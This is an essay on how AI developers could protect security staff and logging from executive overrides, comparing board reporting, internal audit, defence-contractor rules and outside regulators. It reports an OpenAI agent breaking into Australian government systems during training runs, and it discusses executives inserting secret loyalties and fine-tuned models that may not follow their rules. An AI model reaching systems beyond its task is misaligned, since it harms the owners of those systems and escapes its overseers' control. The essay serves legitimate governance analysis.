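In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened. The agent got in early on 19 June Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through old training and test runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September the company sent an email about it to an address that the agency running Medicare keeps for tip-offs from the public.

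The agency's staff took nearly a day and a half to read the email, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent. Australia was therefore responsible for some of the delay, but OpenAI had known about the breach for at least four weeks before it wrote to anyone. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

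Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his second reason, that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Neither reason shows who chose to wait. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to appear, so the hearing could not question the one executive on whom the accountability argument relies.

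OpenAI notified Hugging Face within a day of finding the connection, but took at least four weeks to notify Australia. Both cases occurred in the same summer under the same chief executive, so the reporting line can hardly explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that Hugging Face would probably have discovered OpenAI's involvement anyway, since it had already announced the break-in publicly and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. Australia knew nothing about its breach, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

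A head of security who answered to the board might have shortened the wait, if that officer had told the directors in August and one of them had asked whether Australia knew. But directors also care about the company's reputation, and they might have wanted more facts too. A fixed deadline for notifying victims would have been more reliable, whoever the officer worked for.

Management can sometimes correct itself quickly. When an agent got into a New South Wales government system around the end of September, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. Kwon attributed this to a new alarm that goes off when a model misuses the internet during training. He also said the company would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident. OpenAI made both changes without changing who its head of security reports to, although it made them after a public scandal and while Australia was considering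 mandatory reporting.

### The chief executive's call

In the hypothetical case, the officer at the security desk on Saturday night would normally pass a hard request up the reporting line, but the caller is the chief executive, who is at the top of it. The CISO can advise the chief executive to leave the log on, and might succeed if the two have a good relationship. If the advice fails, the chief executive gets the session with the log off, because the CISO has nobody else in management to appeal to.

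None of the arguments for this design gives much support to that result. No attack is under way, and a log would not slow the session down or hold up anyone's research. The lawsuit is a real concern, but one for the company's lawyers, who could advise on Monday how to protect the resulting record.

The argument from accountability is the weakest here. Hamilton also thought that a single person in charge was safer because the public could watch one person more easily, but the chief executive is asking for two hours in which nobody is watching. The board could demand an explanation afterwards only if it learned about the session, and it would then have only the chief executive's word for what happened. A careful officer might write down the time of the call without the chief executive's permission, and that note could be the only evidence that the session took place.

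## The case for making the head of security answer to the board

Many companies already have a head of internal audit, who leads a unit that checks the company's controls and reports its findings to the board, including things executives might prefer the board not to hear. People who want the head of security to answer to the board mostly want that officer to work on the same terms as internal auditors.

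### The terms on which internal auditors work

Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of audit and approves the unit's budget, its work plan and a charter defining what the auditors may examine. The auditors should have unrestricted access to the records, people and property they need. The board, often through its audit committee, should meet the head of audit without executives present at least once a year, and the institute considers quarterly meetings better practice.

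Audit results go to the board as well as to senior management. Once a year the head of audit must also tell the board whether anything has compromised the unit's independence. The institute's examples include executives pressing auditors to change a finding, and a budget cut that leaves the unit unable to do its work. An executive can still pressure an auditor, but the auditor must then report it, and making a required report is easier than volunteering a complaint about one's boss.

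The head of audit's pay has weaker protection, because the board gives management "input" on pay and appraisal but management runs the process. Requiring a board committee to approve the head of security's pay would go further than the audit profession does. That seems worthwhile, because otherwise a chief executive without the power to fire the head of security could still apply pressure by withholding a bonus.

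The head of audit usually reports to both the board and an executive. The board oversees the audit work, while the executive handles administrative matters such as expenses. The Institute of Internal Auditors prefers that this executive be the chief executive, because reporting at that level gives the head of audit the standing to challenge other executives. The head of audit normally tells management about private conversations with the board, but need not if the conversation concerned an executive's misconduct.

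Under this arrangement, a board committee would appoint the head of security, approve their pay and budget, and have sole power to dismiss them. It would meet them privately and receive reports that no executive had edited. The chief executive would still direct daily work, for example by deciding which system to repair first, and could coordinate the response to a break-in. Keeping these powers with the chief executive answers much of the case for a single chain of command, although a head of security with two superiors will sometimes receive conflicting instructions.

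### Why a security team is not an audit team

The three-lines model divides responsibility for managing risk among three groups. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI companies. Researchers and product teams are the first line, because they build the models and manage the risks that result. The second line normally consists of risk, legal and compliance staff, who oversee those teams by advising them and challenging their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and is the only one outside management.

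Schuett's test for lawyers and compliance staff also works for security teams, though he does not say where those teams belong. Under the test, staff are in the first line if they are responsible for making the company comply, and in the second if they only support others and have no power to decide. A security department usually does both jobs. Staff who grant access to model weights or shut down accounts make decisions, so they are in the first line, which manages risk. A colleague who advises a research team on its request for an exception, but leaves the decision to someone else, is in the second line, which oversees how risk is managed.

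A head of security runs the controls that an auditor would check, which limits how much of the audit model a company can copy. Suppose a head of security with an auditor's job protection tells the board committee that the company logged every use of its model weights last quarter. The head of security's own staff run the log. If they missed a use, or left one out as a favour to a friend, the head of security has a reason not to report it, and a board that relies on this report alone will not find out.

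When a head of audit also runs another part of the company, the Institute of Internal Auditors requires someone else to assess that part and report on it independently to the board. If the extra job is temporary, the outside assessment must continue for a year after the job ends. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives its head of security the protections of an auditor also needs a separate auditor for security.

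The three-lines model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He found somewhat more evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers whose units had been audited perceived a greater decline in risk than other managers did, but this does not show that risk actually fell.

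Critics of the model also complain that the people who oversee risk are too close to the people who profit from it and come to share their attitudes. This criticism supports moving the head of security closer to the board. Another criticism weighs against the move, because dividing responsibility among several groups can leave nobody feeling responsible.

### Proposals for AI developers

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell them what they want to hear. An internal auditor would tell the board how far to trust those reports. Based on public information, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function when Schuett revised the paper in 2024, although his earlier paper had noted that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had a company-wide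 one.

The auditors could hire outside specialists to look for weaknesses in the company's defences by attacking them. They could also check whether staff follow the company's safety framework by attending meetings, interviewing people and reading documents. A framework may require a pause when safeguards are inadequate, but pausing is expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to judge the safeguards good enough.

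Schuett would also let employees take concerns to the auditors, who could bring them to the board. Such auditors could have reviewed OpenAI's case against the three safety researchers it dismissed.

He concedes that auditing causes delays. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors could have added weeks or months by finding flaws in that work. Executives may also find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. This shortage is a serious problem for security audits, because an auditor who cannot read the code that controls access has to rely on the engineer who wrote it to explain it.

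*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how an internal audit unit would operate. The unit would audit the models, the systems around them (including access controls, logging and the protection of weights) and the company's governance. Governance includes the board's oversight and the controls on overrides, so an auditor could ask whether a senior person can secretly set aside a security rule.

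A review of governance alone can be falsely reassuring. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that attackers broke into in 2017. It had written risk registers and incident procedures, but the attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had not fixed. An AI developer could similarly have an excellent policy on access to model weights and an administrator who ignores it.

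Auditors employed by the company know its systems and can keep its secrets inside the company, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their employer. If they recently worked in security, they may also have to review controls they helped to build. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to the company's secrets and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when necessary.

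Auditors normally have unrestricted access, but at an AI developer each additional person with access to the weights adds to the risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions. If the company still refuses technical access, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance. Security staff would probably run the monitored sessions, though, so the people under audit could see which records the auditors had opened.

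Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year, and an unscheduled "rapid" review takes six to eight weeks. Continuous auditing is much faster because software tests the controls automatically and reports failures almost at once, but it is expensive to build, and somebody has to check that the software still works.

Both papers propose a separate audit unit. Neither argues that the head of security should have an auditor's job protection, so they support the board's right to independent information more directly than they support changing who can fire the head of security.

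### What existing rules require

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) already requires a licensed bank, insurer or other financial firm to have a chief information security officer who reports in writing at least once a year to its "senior governing body", normally the board or one of its committees. The report covers the main risks, serious incidents, how well the security programme works and plans to fix its weaknesses. The governing body must also confirm that management has given the programme sufficient resources. The governance section first took effect in March 2017, according to the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Cybersecurity governance* (2023).

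The rule gives the CISO less independence than this suggests. Its governance section does not specify who appoints or dismisses the CISO. If a firm has no board or similar body, the CISO can submit the report to the senior officers responsible for cybersecurity, who may well be the CISO's own managers.

The regulator also weakened the rule while drafting it. A revised draft required the CISO to report serious problems promptly to the governing body, according to a summary on the legal website JD Supra. The final version lets the CISO report them to "senior officer(s)" instead. The draft also defined a CISO as someone able to "direct sufficient resources" to security, but the final definition omits this.

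One provision gives the CISO some leverage. According to Data Protection Report, a legal blog, the CISO and the firm's highest-ranking executive must both file an annual notice of compliance. They either certify that the firm has materially complied with the rules, or admit that it has not and list the failures. If the CISO refuses to certify a false notice, the executive cannot get around the refusal by editing a report, but could try to replace the CISO before the notice is due.

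The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives more protection to a different officer, the data protection officer. It forbids a company to dismiss or penalise this officer for doing the job, or to tell the officer how to do it. It also requires the company to make sure that the officer's other duties do not create a conflict of interest. But a data protection officer mainly advises the company and monitors how it handles personal data.

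European privacy law and the audit profession therefore protect people who check other people's work, while New York lets management decide the job security of people who run the controls. This is a reason to be careful about giving a head of security an auditor's tenure, but not a decisive one, because a bank's CISO is rarely the last person who can stop the chief executive from getting access to something as dangerous as a frontier model without guardrails.

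Some rules may at least push AI developers to have auditors. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, requires them to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage severe risks, according to Gomez and colleagues. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body, but the company can choose who does the assessment. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, so OpenAI and Anthropic would each need one if they listed there.

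### Would directors know enough to help?

The most practical objection is that directors meet rarely and know only what people tell them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Infrequent meetings are a problem even when everyone is honest. A board that meets quarterly could easily have had no meeting between OpenAI's first warning signs in May 2026 and the Hugging Face break-in in July.

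Private meetings and unedited reports would help, and the head of security could call a director in an emergency. But the directors would then depend on the head of security instead of the chief executive for information. They would be better off with a second source, such as a few investigators who worked only for the board committee and could read the security logs themselves.

A committee with its own staff could check a claim without asking the person who made it. For example, the staff could find out whether the company had fixed a weakness that the head of security had reported as fixed. They would be of little use if the directors did not want to know about problems. They would also be insiders with broad access, so the company would have to protect itself against them too.

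### Would directors have the power to act?

Founders can control who sits on a board. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who defy him, so a security chief who answers to Meta's board ultimately depends on him. This is less of a problem at OpenAI, where a nonprofit foundation has a say in choosing directors, and at Anthropic, where a trust does.

Investors can also be a problem, because they may agree with the chief executive that security is making the company lose its lead. Venture capital firms typically take board seats in the start-ups they fund, which lets them influence budgets and the hiring and firing of senior managers (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board committee on AI safety. A founder could not then abolish the committee, but might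 still choose its members.

The dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 is the best-known test of whether an AI company's board can control its chief executive. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned the same day.

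Within a day, according to Fan and Nguyen, sources were reporting that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On 20 November Microsoft announced that the two men would lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Murati, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. On 22 November Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of three. Adam D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat.

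The board had clear legal power to dismiss its chief executive and did so, but it could not make the dismissal last. Almost all of the company's employees were prepared to leave, and a large investor had offered them jobs. A board committee with the formal right to protect a security officer could also be unable to enforce its decision if the chief executive threatened to resign over the officer.

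But keeping a head of security is a much smaller step than firing a popular founder. It seems unlikely that 95 per cent of a company's staff would resign because the board would not let the chief executive dismiss the head of security. The OpenAI dispute also does not appear to have been about security, since a law firm that reviewed it for the company concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the dismissal. The episode is therefore stronger evidence about a board's power to remove a chief executive than about its power to protect someone else from dismissal.

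The directors gave the public no examples of what Altman had allegedly concealed. If an auditor had documented specific cases, the board might have found it easier to persuade employees. This is speculative, and Schuett himself writes that it is difficult to tell what internal audit would have changed, if anything.

When the board was replaced, a head of security who had relied on the old directors' informal promise of support would have had to seek it again from new directors who had promised nothing. A contract would protect the officer better. It could set a fixed term of, say, five years, set the pay in advance, and allow dismissal only for stated causes after a committee vote. New directors could still break the contract, but they would have to compensate the officer and explain their decision.

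A long fixed term would also protect a bad officer. The permitted causes for dismissal would have to include incompetence and misuse of surveillance powers, and the committee would need some way to learn about either. Directors can also misuse investigators, as Hewlett-Packard's board-ordered spying showed. If only the head of security were protected, the chief executive could still punish a junior employee who refused a request. Only the head of security or the committee should be able to discipline that employee for refusing.

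### The call goes to a director

On Saturday night, the officer on duty refuses to switch off the log and calls the head of security, who supports the refusal. The chief executive cannot fire the head of security without the board committee's approval, so the refusal is more likely to last until morning than it was when both the officer and the head of security worked for the chief executive.

Making the head of security answer to the board will fail if the chief executive can find another administrator to turn off logging, so nobody outside the security function should be able to turn it off.

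The chief executive may then call the committee's chair, who can propose a compromise in which the session goes ahead tonight with the log on, but only the committee's staff can read it. This would address a worry about gossip or leaks inside the company, but not a worry about the lawsuit.

Continuous auditing would be more useful than an ordinary audit, which would come too late because even a rapid review takes weeks. If software alerted the committee's staff whenever someone turned off logging for a model without guardrails, the directors could learn of the session while it was still going on, though they would not know what the chief executive had typed. The alert would be reliable only if an administrator who answered to the chief executive could not turn it off along with the logging.

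The chair may also accept the chief executive's reasons and approve the unlogged session. The chair might be right, or might be favoring an old friend. Either way, the head of security would have nobody left to appeal to inside the company.

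## The case for making security answer partly to an outside body

A board that a founder controls can do little to protect a head of security from that founder. People who want security to answer partly to an outside body would give its head a duty that nobody inside the company can cancel.

A duty to an outside body makes it easier for a security officer to refuse an order. An officer who would hesitate to tell the chief executive "I won't" can say "I'm not allowed to", and pressure from the chief executive does not remove the duty. Replacing the officer gains the chief executive little, because the successor has the same duty. If the outside body must also approve the replacement, the chief executive has to explain the dismissal to someone who does not work for them.

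Management could still direct daily security work, as it would if the head of security reported to the board. The outside body would have a say in who holds that job and would be told about serious violations.

### Defence contractors with foreign owners

The most developed version of this arrangement is the American system for foreign-owned companies that handle classified information. A company's owner normally chooses the directors, who choose the chief executive, who chooses the security staff. The US government does not want foreign owners to use this power to get military secrets, but it often wants what their companies make. It therefore lets them keep their shares but limits how they can use them.

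The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company needs a government clearance before any of its employees can see classified information. Its application includes a form about its foreign ties. If the answers raise concerns, the responsible agency, usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), decides how serious the risk is and what the company must do about it. A new applicant under foreign control cannot get a clearance until the required protections are in place.

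The protections depend on how much power the foreign owner has. In one example from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a British investor owns 10 per cent of a company and cannot appoint a director, so a board resolution may be enough. A Danish corporation with 25 per cent and a right to a board seat may require a security control agreement, which puts at least one American outsider with a clearance on the board. If the foreign owner controls the company, DCSA may use a special security agreement or a proxy agreement, which differ mainly in how much control the owner keeps.

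| | Special security agreement | Proxy agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes the owner's shares | The owner | Three American proxy holders |
| The owner's representatives on the board | One or two, always a minority | None |
| Outsiders on the board | Three outside directors | The three proxy holders |
| What the owner can still influence | Ordinary business, through its directors | A few major decisions, such as a merger or bankruptcy |
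| Access to the most secret information | May need a separate government decision | No extra restriction |

DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, a template for such contracts, makes it hard for an owner to remove a proxy holder. The owner nominates the first three, but they must be American residents with no earlier ties to the owner or the company, and DCSA must approve them. The owner can remove one only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or, with DCSA's permission, for violating the agreement. The remaining proxy holders nominate any successor. The owner can veto nominees without giving a reason. After three vetoes in a row, however, the third nominee takes the seat if DCSA approves, unless the owner appeals for reasonable cause. Pay terms stay fixed for as long as a proxy holder serves, so the owner cannot use pay as a threat.

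Both kinds of agreement require a permanent board committee, the government security committee. Its members are the outsiders and any company officers on the board who hold clearances, so a chief executive with a clearance and a board seat normally sits on it too. Under the proxy template, a proxy holder must chair the committee.

The company's facility security officer, who runs its protection of classified information, advises the committee and attends its meetings. Management selects this officer, but the chair must agree to the appointment and to any replacement. The template also requires the officer and the committee members to make sure DCSA learns of any known violation or attempted violation. DCSA meets the committee at least once a year and can inspect the company without notice.

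This officer is more independent in appointment, dismissal and reporting than any head of security at a frontier developer is known to be. But the dismissal clause does not mention pay, so management could still withhold a rise.

These protections guard against foreign owners rather than chief executives. At a contractor without foreign control, the senior management official, usually the chief executive, appoints the facility security officer without needing an outsider's approval. An American developer that took on classified work would ordinarily come under this weaker arrangement. The government has detailed ways to protect a security officer from people it distrusts, but it does not use most of them to protect security officers from American executives.

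### Keeping an executive away from the secrets

Part 117 also lets a company exclude some of its leaders from classified material. The company lists everyone with enough authority or ownership to influence its classified work. The agency can require each of them to obtain a clearance or let the board exclude them. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution naming the person and affirming that they do not need access, will not have it, and cannot harm the classified work from their position, and sends the agency a copy.

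The senior management official cannot use exclusion as a permanent alternative to a clearance. A new chief executive awaiting clearance can be excluded temporarily, provided a cleared employee takes over their duties under the rules. The facility security officer and the head of the insider-threat programme cannot be excluded even temporarily, so both must always hold a clearance.

A defence contractor's security staff may have to keep classified information from their own chief executive, which suggests that a company can function even when its boss lacks access to something important. But this exclusion applies to people the government has not cleared, while an AI developer's chief executive who wants an unlogged session may be someone everybody has trusted for years.

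A chief executive who holds a clearance still cannot set aside the rules. A contractor that wants a waiver must explain in writing why it cannot reasonably comply, propose other safeguards and say how long the waiver should last. It must follow the rules until the agency approves the waiver.

Part 117 covers classified information, while a developer's model weights are normally private property. Congress could write similar rules for weights, but a founder is harder to keep at a distance than a foreign parent company. The proxy template can require approval for the parent's visits and control its electronic communications with the contractor, whereas a founder who is also chief executive works in the building and gives engineers instructions all day.

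Giving the founder's votes to proxy holders would be drastic, since it would take control of the company away from the person who built it. Two much milder measures would let the founder keep running the business. One would require an outside director to agree before the company replaces its head of security, and the other would create a duty to report attempted violations to an agency.

### Elon Musk's guests at Twitter

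Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and became its only director, so a head of security who answered to the board would have been answering to Musk. But Twitter was also under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, and Musk could not cancel the order.

Twitter had agreed to the order earlier that year after violating a previous one from 2011. The 2022 order required a comprehensive privacy and security programme, including controls on who could reach user data and the company's internal systems. It also prohibited Twitter from misrepresenting how far it let outsiders see users' information. (Peiter Zatko, a former head of security at Twitter, separately complained about the company's defences that summer.)

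In early December, Musk let several outside writers examine Twitter's internal records. One posted on Twitter that her team had "extensive, unfiltered access" to the company's communications and systems. FTC staff saw such posts and asked the company what access it had allowed.

In a letter to Congress, the FTC (2024) said that Musk had reportedly told staff to give one outsider "full access to everything at Twitter", with "No limits at all". The company assigned this person a laptop and an internal account meant to have greater privileges than an average employee's. Longtime information security employees intervened, worried that this would expose users' private information and violate the FTC's order. The outside writers did not get direct access and instead worked with employees, who looked things up in the systems for them.

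The FTC concluded that Musk had directed employees to do things that would have violated the order. Its letter was defending the investigation to a hostile congressional committee, so it had a reason to stress the order's usefulness. The letter also cites a newspaper article for Musk's exact words. But the FTC admitted that the writers had received less access than their posts suggested, which makes its account somewhat easier to believe.

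The employees did not stop Musk's project, and the writers still got material from Twitter's systems. But because of the order, the writers had to go through an employee instead of accessing users' private data directly. This was an important difference for users whose direct messages were in those systems.

In November, Musk told employees that Twitter would do whatever it took to follow the letter and spirit of the order, according to The Wall Street Journal. Security staff could therefore present their caution as carrying out his stated policy. The case would be stronger evidence for outside duties if he had told them to ignore the order and they had refused.

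The order had an effect that week without the FTC having to act. FTC staff learned about the writers' access from public posts. The security employees already knew that the order existed and that the FTC could investigate later, and this seems to have been enough to influence them.

An outside duty still needs someone inside the company to carry it out. By the FTC's account, Twitter's chief privacy officer, chief information officer and chief compliance officer had all left during the upheaval that autumn. That left nobody responsible for adapting the company's data policies to the order. The employees who intervened happened to still be there, but another round of layoffs might have removed them. The contractor rules handle this better because they do not allow the main security posts to stay vacant.

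Twitter asked a federal court to remove the order, and the court ruled on the request on 16 November 2023, according to a letter from the House Judiciary Committee (2024). The FTC says the attempt failed, and the order remained in force. Twitter's new owner had replaced most of its leadership in a year, but he had not been able to remove the company's duty to an outside body.

### What AI developers owe outsiders now

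AI developers already owe some security duties to outsiders. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to plan for insider threats as well as outside attackers. Its measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights. The code also calls for a board committee or another independent body to oversee how the company manages severe risks. It assigns duties to executives by role but does not specify who can dismiss the head of security or whether a chief executive can have an unlogged session.

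Signing the code is voluntary, although the European AI Act behind it is binding. A developer could comply with the code even if its committee received good reports about insider threats in general but never asked about the chief executive.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", so it covers insiders. But the law lets the company make most decisions about who is authorised, so a chief executive who can authorise their own access may never count as unauthorised.

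SB 53 addresses executives more directly in its section on whistleblowers. The largest developers must let employees who work on the most serious risks report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though they need not share a report with any officer or director accused in it. This exception could keep a complaint about the chief executive from going straight to that person. But the complaint still goes to people who may be the chief executive's friends, and it may take up to three months to reach them, which is a long time if someone is misusing a model now.

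New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach and gives oversight to the state's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates security at banks. The Act covers insiders much as California's law does, and probably leaves the same problem with executives who can authorise themselves. The department already asks banks who their security chief is, and may at least ask AI developers the same.

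The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, with an external auditor and a board committee. Those controls could cover insiders, including executives. But a security officer who cited the accord to a chief executive would be relying on the chief executive's own promise, which is weaker than an order that a court will enforce.

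The European code and the two state laws can expose or punish a company after something goes wrong. None of them requires an outsider to agree before the company dismisses its head of security, a protection that foreign-owned defence contractors have to provide.

### Giving the outside body some leverage

Defence contractors accept intrusive rules because they want classified contracts. An AI developer would need a similarly strong reason to let an outsider protect its head of security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and uses them to design options for AI.

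Mitch and colleagues' strictest option is a law covering every developer of high-risk models. They expect it to achieve the most security and impose the greatest burden. Government inspectors could visit a company, try to break through its defences, and suspend its operations if it did not comply. A milder option, similar to the contractor system, would require developers to meet security standards before federal agencies could use their models. A developer that disliked the standards could give up the government's business, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a company with millions of other customers than for a maker of military radar.

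Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different incentive for developers. The government would license several private bodies to certify them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. The private bodies would examine the whole company, including its processes and the models it uses only internally. That matters for security because an executive could misuse a model long before any customer sees it.

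A private body of this kind could certify a developer only if it had a say in any dismissal of the head of security. If the chief executive fired the head of security without the body's consent, the company would lose its legal protection. Ball does not propose this, but it would fit his scheme. Developers would have an incentive to choose the most lenient body, and Ball includes safeguards against bodies lowering their standards to attract them.

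### Capture, delay and politics

An outside body may come to share the interests of the company it oversees. The Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, worried about how well outside directors and proxy holders were doing their job. *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018), which it published, concluded that their role could be "significantly strengthened" and warned that such boards have to "serve multiple masters", since they owe duties to the company and its shareholders as well as to the government.

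The company pays these directors. Under most agreements, they serve for five years or for the length of the agreement, and then need a new nomination to continue. A director who wants another term has a reason to avoid annoying people at the company.

The Defense Security Service planned to require regular evaluations and training, and to reject most nominees who already served on more than three other boards. It also said it would withdraw its approval from directors who could no longer do the job. These remedies are sensible, but the threat of withdrawal also makes outside directors more dependent on the agency, and a director who fears both the company and the government is not especially independent.

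Consulting an outside body could also cause delays, so management would still need the power to act first during a break-in and report afterwards. Delay is less of a problem for requests to remove a safeguard. If the safeguard stays on until the outside body answers, a slow answer holds up the request but does not expose the model.

Governments can also respond quickly if they prepare to. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which considers how the United States might safely run a single national AI project, suggests an emergency channel for dangerous findings. It would be modelled on an American system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, that system cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The paper also proposes a channel for staff with safety objections,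 which would have to resolve those objections instead of just recording them. A security officer who refuses a powerful executive needs something similar, because a regulator that only acknowledges the officer's report leaves the officer to face the executive without help.

Political direction is the hardest of these problems to fix. The FTC's inquiry into Twitter asked about layoffs as well as user data and, according to critics quoted by The Wall Street Journal, demanded every internal communication about Musk. The FTC replied that the departures had badly weakened the teams protecting user data. That is a good reason to ask who was still running security, but a much weaker one for demanding all internal communications about Musk.

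House Republicans spent a year fighting the FTC over the investigation, which was still open in February 2024, according to Bloomberg News' *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024). Whoever was right, security staff at an AI developer would find it harder to rely on a regulator that half the country saw as a political weapon. A government could also protect a friendly chief executive from its own rules. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the White House accord, and that person could easily be more or less strict with a company depending on its relations with the president.

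An agency with access to a developer's logs and a say over its head of security could also become dangerous. A head of state might want a model without guardrails as much as any chief executive does, and some security services have escaped their overseers' control.

It would help to give the outside body only a few defensive powers. It could block the dismissal of a security officer, receive reports of violations and check that logs still exist, but it could not order staff to open an account, hand over weights or investigate an employee. A politician who captured it could do harm by protecting a bad security officer or ignoring a good one, but could not use it to get hold of the model.

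### Saturday night, with a duty to an agency

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case has accepted terms like those of a foreign-owned defence contractor. The officer on duty tells the chief executive that nobody in the company can approve an unlogged session. The company can ask the agency in writing for a waiver, giving its reasons and proposing other safeguards. The agency will probably not answer before Monday, so the chief executive cannot have the session that night.

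The chief executive could still get much of what they want. As at Twitter, an employee could type the chief executive's questions into the model with logging on. This would let the chief executive prepare for a briefing, but not keep the questions secret. A chief executive who refused this arrangement would have to explain why.

Pressing the officer further would be risky for the chief executive, because the officer must report any attempt to get around the rule and the company cannot replace the head of security without the outside chair's consent. The contractor template does not give this protection to the junior officer who took the call.

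The lawsuit remains a problem, since a report to the agency is one more document the other side's lawyers might try to obtain. The Monday briefing creates a less obvious problem if the agency that wants it also oversees the company's security. Its officials may be eager to see what the model can do and approve the waiver without asking many questions. Or they may have suggested the unlogged session themselves, in which case the officer would be reporting it to the people who asked for it.

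## Rules that no executive can waive

A chief executive who wants an unlogged session with a dangerous model needs someone's permission, and a subordinate, a director or an agency official might give it. Some people therefore care less about whom the head of security reports to than about whether anyone has the power to grant the exception.

A written rule does not bind executives by itself, because the people who wrote it can usually rewrite it. A company can strengthen the rule by building it into its systems. Suppose staff can use a guardrail-free model only through a service that records every session, and no single account can stop the recording. A security officer then cannot exempt an executive from being recorded. Engineers could still change the service, but it would take several of them, and the code repository would show the change. In practice, such a rule prevents any executive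 from waiving it alone, quickly and in secret, but does not make waiving it impossible.

### Why executives are the hardest insiders to guard against

The main argument for rules that no executive can waive comes from Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider insiders, especially senior executives, the most significant threat. An executive may already have the permissions needed to insert a secret loyalty into a model or to access one without guardrails. If not, the executive could demand them instead of breaking in as a hacker would, and the employee who receives the demand has every reason to help.

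Forethought expects the problem to grow as models improve. Companies will probably let fewer people use their most dangerous models, which is sensible protection against thieves and terrorists. But the restrictions may not apply to the chief executive, and they could make it easier for the chief executive to misuse the models, because fewer colleagues would have access and might notice. AI systems may also take over the research. Many researchers need powerful models for their work today, but a company that no longer needs the researchers could leave only its leaders with access.

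The argument concerns executives' permissions more than their character. Forethought acknowledges that it depends on AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, and does not claim that any current executive is planning a coup.

Another, more ordinary reason to limit what executives can do is that criminals target their accounts, and anyone who takes over an executive's account can do anything the executive can. *Executive Security Spotlight* (2023), a survey by the IT and security software vendor Ivanti, found that 35 per cent of executives who had received phishing messages had clicked on a link or sent money, compared with 8 per cent of office workers.

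### What Forethought would have developers do

Forethought suggests that staff should access guardrail-free models only through an interface that logs and monitors their use, or with permission from several people. A developer could also avoid training such models. If it needed one for a particular test, it could fine-tune one and perhaps delete it afterwards. If no such model existed, a chief executive would have to tell somebody to make one before using it.

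Fine-tuning is the weakest point in this scheme, because any run might produce a model that doesn't follow its rules. Forethought raises the possibility of logging all fine-tuning and automatically testing the results. But it warns that someone might game the tests, and calls for more research.

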